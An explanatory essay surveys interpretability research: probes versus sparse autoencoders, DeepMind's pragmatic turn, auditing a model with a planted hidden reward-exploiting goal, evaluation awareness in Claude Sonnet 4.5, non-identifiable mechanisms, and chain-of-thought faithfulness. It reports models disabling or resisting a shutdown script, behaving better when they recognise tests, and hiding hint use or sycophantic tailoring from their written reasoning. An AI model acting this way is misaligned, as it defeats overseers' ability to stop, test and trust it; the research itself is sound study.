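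They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, text meant to trick a model into answering. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

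The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't separate even the training examples well. A sparse probe using around 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

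One reason is that autoencoders lose information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Another possible reason is that the model doesn't represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might not have performed best.

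The autoencoder did help in one way. One of its most useful features was for question marks, and it led the researchers to discover that all the questions in the dataset were harmless. They corrected this flaw before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well with simpler methods. They also tested probes on many more datasets, and according to Smith and colleagues, the sparse probes rarely did better, mainly when many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger method for comparison.

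*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study, suggests that the usual measure of quality had been a poor guide. It used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, still defend the method for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for, but accept that it may be less effective for acting on known ones. The question-mark feature fits their defense, since nobody would have trained a probe for question marks without already suspecting a problem.

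The linear probe performed best. It shows that Gemma's activations contain information about harmful intent, but it doesn't explain how the model computes this information or show whether the model uses it. That may not matter to someone who only wants to detect harmful prompts.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. By July 2025, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping for a complete account of a model. According to the interview's summary, detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be enough to "muddle through", as long as other safeguards fill the gaps.

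Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks, and its members say they have been disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They mention several obstacles: autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, models partly compensate when researchers remove components, and networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading models. They suspect that a network has some clear structure behind its main behaviour and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. They think most successes so far have come from the clear structure.

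The team now judges a project by whether it helps with a practical goal. Researchers choose a "North Star", such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then a "proxy task" they can measure on today's models. Success on the task would convince them they had made progress. The task can involve understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Researchers may explore without a proxy task, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work is productive. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including asking the model questions and reading its written reasoning.

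*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example in which the simplest method was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read only its written reasoning, not its activations, and this suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't follow at once, rather than trying to survive. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

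This is a good explanation of why Gemini disabled the script, and changing the prompt was a test of it, but it is limited to one setting. The team notes that in later work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The team says in the post that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering, but it doesn't claim that the goal is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. It thinks such work should be judged, like other work, by whether it helps with real tasks and not by how closely an autoencoder rebuilds the activations.

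### What critics of the change said

One commenter objected that people can rarely predict what a deep discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its practical benefits, least of all by benefits within ten years, and requiring such justification may cause a field to miss its most important results. One reply was that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. The Google DeepMind team grants that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do, because they enjoy that work most. This disagreement is hard to settle because the examples of curiosity-driven research are famous successes, and there is no record of how often such research found nothing.

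Another commenter worried about choosing methods by how well they work on current models. For instance, researchers can sometimes extract a model's secret by starting its answer with "My secret is", but a more capable model might notice the trick. The commenter therefore suggested testing methods on models trained to expect it.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse models, defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers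 can devise.

A commenter replied that answering any question about a model with certainty requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. No one can do that for a large model. The commenter saw little difference between Gao's aim and the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that are only more reliable. The two aims still differ somewhat, because Gao would keep studying why a method works after the Google DeepMind team had found a working one.

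### Does looking inside help in practice?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an *auditing game*. They trained a model on made-up documents about errors in the systems that score chatbots' answers, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Four teams who knew nothing about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model.

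Three of the teams discovered the hidden goal. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. The other three had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Google DeepMind praises the study but notes that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. In a real audit, the goal may not be written down anywhere.

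Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a problem that nobody had planted. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. In 300 attempts it took 2,071 actions, and 32.6 percent of them weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there.

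A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the model had written anything, with a score of 0.80 on the same scale as before. In the best case, steering the model along a probe's direction corrected 85 percent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones. At the same error rate, about 326 of 1,000 actions would be invented without steering and about 96 with it.

The researchers were much less successful at explaining the mistakes. The best combination of attention heads and MLPs they found corrected only 8.9 percent of them. The list of actions clearly mattered, but scrambling it often made no difference. This was because in half of the valid steps the model had used the same page element before and could find it in its own history. The sparse autoencoder's features had no obvious connection to the problem.

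So far this supports the pragmatic approach, since steering worked without an explanation. But steering lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format. The direction had partly depended on the format. Gao had warned about this kind of failure. Because the researchers didn't know why steering worked, they had to try another format to discover the problem.

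A simpler way to catch these particular mistakes is to have ordinary software check whether each action is on the list, which it can do without errors or access to the model's activations. This check wouldn't supply a replacement action, but steering doesn't ensure a sensible choice either. The 85 percent figure measures only whether the model stopped inventing actions, and some invented actions remained. A fair test of interpretability should compare it with simple alternatives like this.

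Aghzal and colleagues count an explanation as successful only if it also helps to improve the model. They take this standard, called *actionability*, from Orgad and colleagues (2026), who point out that few mechanistic findings have led to concrete improvements so far. Actionability is a sensible test of research that promises practical benefits, but a poor way to judge whether an explanation is true. The explanation of how a small transformer adds on a circle is one of the best available, yet it doesn't help improve the network, because the network already adds correctly.

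### When a good test result is weak evidence

People who prefer testing to explanation must assume that a model will behave in use as it did in the tests. This assumption can be wrong, partly because some failures are too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in a million answers, 10,000 tests would miss it 99 percent of the time. A developer would need about 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

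Examining a network's internals doesn't automatically solve this, because a probe run on 10,000 prompts still covers only those prompts. An explanation helps if it indicates which inputs to test, as Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did with long nested lists.

The other problem is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as outside it, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real cases, recognises 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tests will show misbehaviour in only 0.5 percent of cases. Running more tests will make that figure more precise but no closer to 5 percent.

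Something like this happened in 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

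The 8 percent isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use. The tests were artificial, and subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. The direction might also have included something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the misbehaviour rather than uncovered it. The Google DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says that researchers must check for it. Despite these doubts, the experiment showed that researchers couldn't rely on the zero. They would have had trouble learning this by writing better tests, because the model could recognise text written by another language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them.

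Someone in the discussion asked why Anthropic didn't steer the model the other way, so that it always believed it was being tested. If that worked, it might produce good behaviour, but the developer would depend on the model never learning otherwise.

### What internal evidence adds to a safety case

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways often have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The format suits the assurance view because engineers start from the claim that someone wants to rely on and work out what would support it. An explanation of the system belongs in the argument only where a step depends on it.

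A developer might claim that a chatbot will rarely help users deceive other people, and argue for this in three steps: the model rarely did so in tests, the tests resembled what users ask for, and the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Ordinary testing can support the first step, and records of real conversations can support the second. Internal evidence is most useful for the third. Steering showed that the third step was false for Sonnet 4.5 on the tests Anthropic had been using, even though the researchers understood the model very incompletely.

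Finding a fault in an argument is easier than completing it. If steering had left the rate at zero, the model might have been well behaved, or the researchers might have subtracted the wrong direction. To tell which, they would need independent evidence that the direction tracks awareness of tests, for example that adding it makes the model treat ordinary conversations as tests. Barez and colleagues accept that behavioural safety measures can fail against a deceptive model, but say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are good enough to make up for this. They list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using mechanistic methods.

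Internal evidence can also become less reliable when developers act on it. A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that if a developer keeps changing a model until a detector stops responding, the model may still have the problem in a form the detector misses. Using the detector to select among finished models is safer than training against it, but can lead to the same result more slowly. The commenter thought a deeper understanding might remain more reliable, because developers could correct the cause of a problem and not just remove the signal.

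In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one commenter listed safety cases among the kinds of work that mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, without making models any better. That is a fair warning about how companies might use safety cases, but a regulator or customer deciding whether to rely on an existing model needs evidence about the model as it is. If that evidence includes a claim about the model's mechanism, they also need to know whether a different mechanism would fit the same experiments equally well.

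## Whether a network has one true mechanism

A mechanism is *non-identifiable* when the evidence fits several incompatible descriptions of it equally well. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a model refuses dangerous requests because of a particular circuit, and every experiment so far is consistent with that claim. If a different, incompatible circuit would have passed the same experiments, the developer has found only a candidate explanation. In that case there is no single mechanistic account, and people need some further standard for choosing among the candidates.

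People want a shorter description of a network in place of its weights, such as "this neuron computes OR and that one computes AND". The weights are known, but more than one such description may fit them.

### Tens of thousands of explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for incompatible explanations of networks small enough to check every candidate. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR. An explanation had to state which logic gates the network computes and where it computes them. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they named different gates or placed the same gates in different neurons.

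There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". Another is "only the first input is 1, or only the second is", which has different intermediate steps. Both give the same outputs, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses.

In the strategy Méloux and colleagues call *where-then-what*, researchers first find a circuit that does the task on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. The small network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. A reading of a circuit is consistent if the gates it assigns to earlier neurons always predict the values it assigns to later ones. The circuits had about 536 consistent readings each on average, or over 45,000 in total.

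There are so many readings partly because a neuron's activity can take many values while a gate's output is only 0 or 1, so someone has to choose which values count as 1. In the two-unit XOR network, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It looks like OR if anything above 0 counts as 1, and like AND if only 2 does. Some readings of this kind didn't fit the later neurons in Méloux and colleagues' networks, but many did.

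In the *what-then-where* strategy, researchers start with an algorithm, look for neurons whose values match its intermediate steps, and test the match by intervention. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The 45,000 circuits are less varied than the total would suggest, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed every intervention in the same network.

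Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which use the same components for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

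Those layers had only three neurons each, so the result is only weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

### Swapping one step of a computation

The interventions in the second strategy come from *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to say whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural hypothesis is that the network checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The table shows what this algorithm would do, both normally and if someone replaced its first step.

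| Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Do the comparisons agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| A A B C, with the first step taken from D E F F | No | No | Yes |

To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on D E F F, copy the activations that supposedly hold the answer about the first pair, and paste them into a run on A A B C. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer yes, although it answers no to each input on its own. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

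Researchers have to decide what to swap. The simplest choice is a set of neurons, but the answer about the first pair might lie along a direction that involves many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

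### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, the test is trivial. Given any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts. The conditions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer's activations still identify the input exactly.
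- Every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered neurons to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, the proof works because a swap combines coordinates from two inputs, and the combination usually matches no single input. Nothing determines which activations the combination should represent, so we can choose a map that converts it into activations for which the network gives the required answer. The map then contains the algorithm's intermediate step, whether or not the network does.

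The two-unit XOR network doesn't meet these conditions. Its h₁ and h₂ are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so no map of that layer can recover which input was 1. Causal abstraction can therefore rule out the algorithm that first checks whether *only the first* input is 1. Large language models are less likely to lose information in this way. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all the information about their input, if one ignores rounding.

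The researchers also trained such maps. In a small network that had learned the matching task, the two comparisons seemed much easier to find in the first layer than in the third when the maps were linear. This difference disappeared with nonlinear maps, which reached over 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it, and the researchers attribute this result to the limited capacity of their maps.

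Researchers then tested language models from the Pythia family on the task of naming the person who isn't the giver. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. Yet by using nonlinear maps, the researchers could match an algorithm for the task to untrained models of every size with 100 percent accuracy. A perfect score on this test is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm.

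Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss steps that a network represents nonlinearly, but allowing any map lets them find whatever they look for.

### Features come in different sizes

The choice of parts raises a similar problem. Many researchers hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder would find a network's real features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a list of such features should be unique, complete and *atomic*, meaning that no feature on it breaks down into others.

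To test for completeness, they trained autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768.

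Many features in larger dictionaries turned out to be combinations of simpler ones, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and shape, and a blue square then takes two features to describe. A dictionary of nine can have one for each coloured shape, and the blue square then takes only one. Autoencoder training rewards descriptions that use few active features, so it favours the nine combinations over the six simpler features.

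Leask and colleagues found real cases of this by training a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

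This disagreement is milder than the one over XOR, because both dictionaries in the colour example are correct and anyone can translate between them. It matters when someone wants to count a model's concepts or claim to have listed them all. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and remain unsure whether a unique list exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task.

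### Two networks that add differently

Whether different networks learn the same mechanism for the same task is a separate question from how many descriptions fit one network. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks can learn different mechanisms even for modular addition.

The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed treats numbers as angles on circles and adds the angles. Zhong and colleagues call this the *clock* method. They trained a similar network with its attention fixed equally on both numbers, and it learned another method, the *pizza*. The pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them and uses the midpoint's direction from the centre.

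On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9, directly opposite 3, and their sum of 18 also counts as 6. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, with a slice of pizza at either end. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all share that midpoint, but their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

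Zhong and colleagues could tell which method a network used. In a pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, as expected from the pizza method's trouble with opposite numbers. When they kept only one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. Even with three circles, the pizza network got only 91 percent of sums right, while the clock network got them all.

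"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports a sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention was allowed to depart further from equal shares. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers met the paper's standard for arranging numbers on circles.

The evidence favours one description of each network, so this is not non-identifiability. But even someone who has fully explained one network can't assume that the explanation holds for another that was trained on the same data and performs equally well.

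Whether the methods differ depends on the level of explanation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from several of its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) adds that both kinds of network turn their internal representations into scores in the same way.

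Both analyses cover modular addition in detail and support a common high-level description. But explaining why a network gives less confident answers for numbers on opposite sides of the circle still requires knowing that it uses the pizza method.

### Dead salmon

Researchers can also find a mechanism where there is none. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches.

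*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from research on neural networks. In one demonstration, the language model BERT, with random weights, processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this with some success. The paper also cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable autoencoder features in transformers with random weights.

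The usual statistical correction for multiple tests would remove the chance correlations, but the probe may have detected something real, because even a random network passes on information about the words in its input. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that the network works out whether a review is positive.

An easy safeguard is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all 20 random copies, the chance of this happening by luck is at most 1 in 21. This test would have revealed the problem with Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores. But it doesn't solve the XOR problem, because it can't be used to decide between two accounts that fit a trained network equally well.

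### Replies to the different problems

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from an observation to a mechanism into separate questions. Researchers should ask whether the network uses the information they found, what each part does with it, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other networks or with other methods. They should also ask how much each answer depends on how they measured it. The dead salmon mostly concern whether a network uses the information, while the rival accounts of XOR concern what its parts do, so one reply is unlikely to address both.

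*Restricting the alignment maps* is the most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues. Their own results give it some support. In the largest model they tested, linear maps became more accurate as the model improved during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can represent sequences in clearly nonlinear ways, but that nobody then knew of a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model. Linearity is therefore a reasonable but unproven starting assumption for language models.

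Even linear maps can mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the example of a language model with an added neuron that registers the subject's gender but affects nothing. Suppose one coordinate determines whether the verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1), and the added neuron is −3 for "he" and +3 for "she". The activations are (−1, −3) for "he" and (−1, 3) for "she". A researcher takes the activations for "he" and replaces their component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the component from "she". This adds 3 to both coordinates, giving (2, 0), and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, even though the gender neuron has no effect.

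*Requiring predictions on new inputs* addresses another part of Sutter and colleagues' result. Their nonlinear maps had low accuracy on sentences with names they hadn't been trained on, because they had largely memorised the training names. This is a good reason to distrust any alignment tested only on familiar inputs. The requirement can't help with XOR, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the 85 circuits already get all of them right.

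For XOR, *more varied interventions* are more promising. Suppose a network has two identical neurons, and either is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with either neuron alone passes the test. Removing each neuron alone and then both together shows that the network has a backup, so a full account of the mechanism would include both neurons. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from looking for the smallest part that can do the job instead of asking what the whole network does.

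Hu and colleagues give a biological example of how much the choice of intervention matters. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. They recommend stating exactly what a part is supposed to do, then predicting which later values an intervention should change and which it should not. This could eliminate some of the 159 matches for XOR, because the test that found them compared only final outputs. But researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining accounts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

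Another option is to choose by *explanatory virtues* such as simplicity, as scientists often do and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend. Simplicity is a reason to reject those of Sutter and colleagues' maps that are far more complicated than the algorithms they supposedly reveal. It is less useful for choosing among Méloux and colleagues' circuits, many of which were equally small, and it gives no reason to prefer either of the two identical neurons. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

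*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends *treating explanations as statistical estimates*. Researchers would first specify the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and a measure of error D. They would then give each explanation e a score:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The explanation is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest possible score. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method found. When at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number of ties, and allowing more kinds of explanation can only increase it. A researcher can also get a unique answer by allowing very few explanations, but readers can then see that the uniqueness came from an assumption.

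This approach doesn't decide between the rival accounts of XOR, but it would stop a researcher from presenting one as the only account. It also shows that someone who believes in a single true mechanism needs much of the same evidence as someone who only wants a useful model. Someone who believes in a single mechanism has to show that the evidence excludes rival algorithms before claiming to have found the true one.

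The remaining reply is to accept different accounts for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This reply suits autoencoder dictionaries of different sizes and descriptions of the clock and the pizza at different levels. It also fits the view that an explanation should answer the asker's question.

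A rule for picking the better explanation is a poor fit when the explanations disagree about something that matters to the person using them. If a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model and two separate circuits can each produce it, disabling one may leave the ability intact. The developer needs to find both circuits rather than choose between the explanations.

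## Whether explanations that satisfy people are true, and whether true ones help them

Few users see a circuit-level explanation of a model. When they want to know why a chatbot gave an answer, they ask it, and it replies within seconds in fluent prose. Most explanations of neural networks that people read are now of this kind, so it matters whether they are true and whether they help the people who read them.

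### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude claimed that it carried the one when it added 36 and 59. This claim is a good test case because Anthropic's researchers have traced the two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses instead. One path estimates the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. One of its features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Neither path can give the answer alone, but together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

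The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in the conversation containing its claim to have carried the 1, and found the same features involved.

Separate evidence supports the researchers' interpretation of the last-digit feature. The feature also becomes active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The model has to predict the volume's publication year, 1995, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

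The model's reply correctly proves that the answer is 95 and would help a child learn to add, but it is a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry can only cause errors in sums that need a carry, while a bad estimate could make the model's answer wrong by ten on a sum such as 31 + 42, which needs none.

Training could easily produce this gap. Training on "36 + 59 = 95" makes the model more likely to output "95", by whatever internal route works. Training on a pupil's account of a sum also makes the model more likely to output the pupil's words, but it never compares that account with the activations that produce the model's own answer. Later training with rewards doesn't correct this, because a person scoring an explanation can judge whether it is clear and mathematically sound but can't see the activations. The developer would already have to know the mechanism to reward faithful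 explanations directly.

The same ignorance makes explanations hard to test. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that nobody has a set of true explanations to compare a model's explanations with. Researchers can rarely trace a circuit as they did for this sum, so most use indirect tests.

### Hints that models leave out

An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused the answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This reasoning could be part of the mechanism, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut such reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which the difficulty of the task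 affected how much the written reasoning mattered.

In another test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts, for example, the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) for the new question, and wrote arguments for it based on the question's content. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

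Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models that had such training. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. A language model used as a judge classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. DeepSeek-R1's rate was now 74.8 percent. Young thinks this differs from the earlier result probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model itself may have changed.

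The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain telltale phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall rate by this method was 82.6 percent. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 68.3 percent by the first method and 98.9 percent by the second. A model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting that it relied on that opinion, and the two methods treat such cases differently.

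Models also acknowledge some influences more often than others. They acknowledged hints that supposedly came from a stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but only 35.5 percent when the hint was that they had given the same answer before. A model may also acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but not in the answer the user sees. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

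### Influences that are harder to spot

A hint in the question is easy to notice and mention. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied less obvious influences in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and gave the models information about the user's views. This information was sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in a document returned by a software tool, as when a model searches someone's email.

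The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's views even though the reasoning recorded no decision to do so. For every model, this happened 3 to 21 percentage points more often when the information came through the tool. They also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers that had been tailored to the user. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved its score by only about 0.02 at most.

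Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) note that hints have become less informative because recent models often ignore them, so they looked instead for the influence of a model's own values. In one task, they asked a model to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told it that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so about half of its answers should fall on each side if the donations have no influence.

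For the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90 percent of the answers fell on the side that helped the good cause. If unbiased runs split evenly, about 80 percent of the runs must have been biased, because half of the remaining 20 percent would land on the good side by chance. The same estimate for GPT-5.6 was 16 percent. No single run can be identified as biased, but if most runs include a denial, some of the denials must be false.

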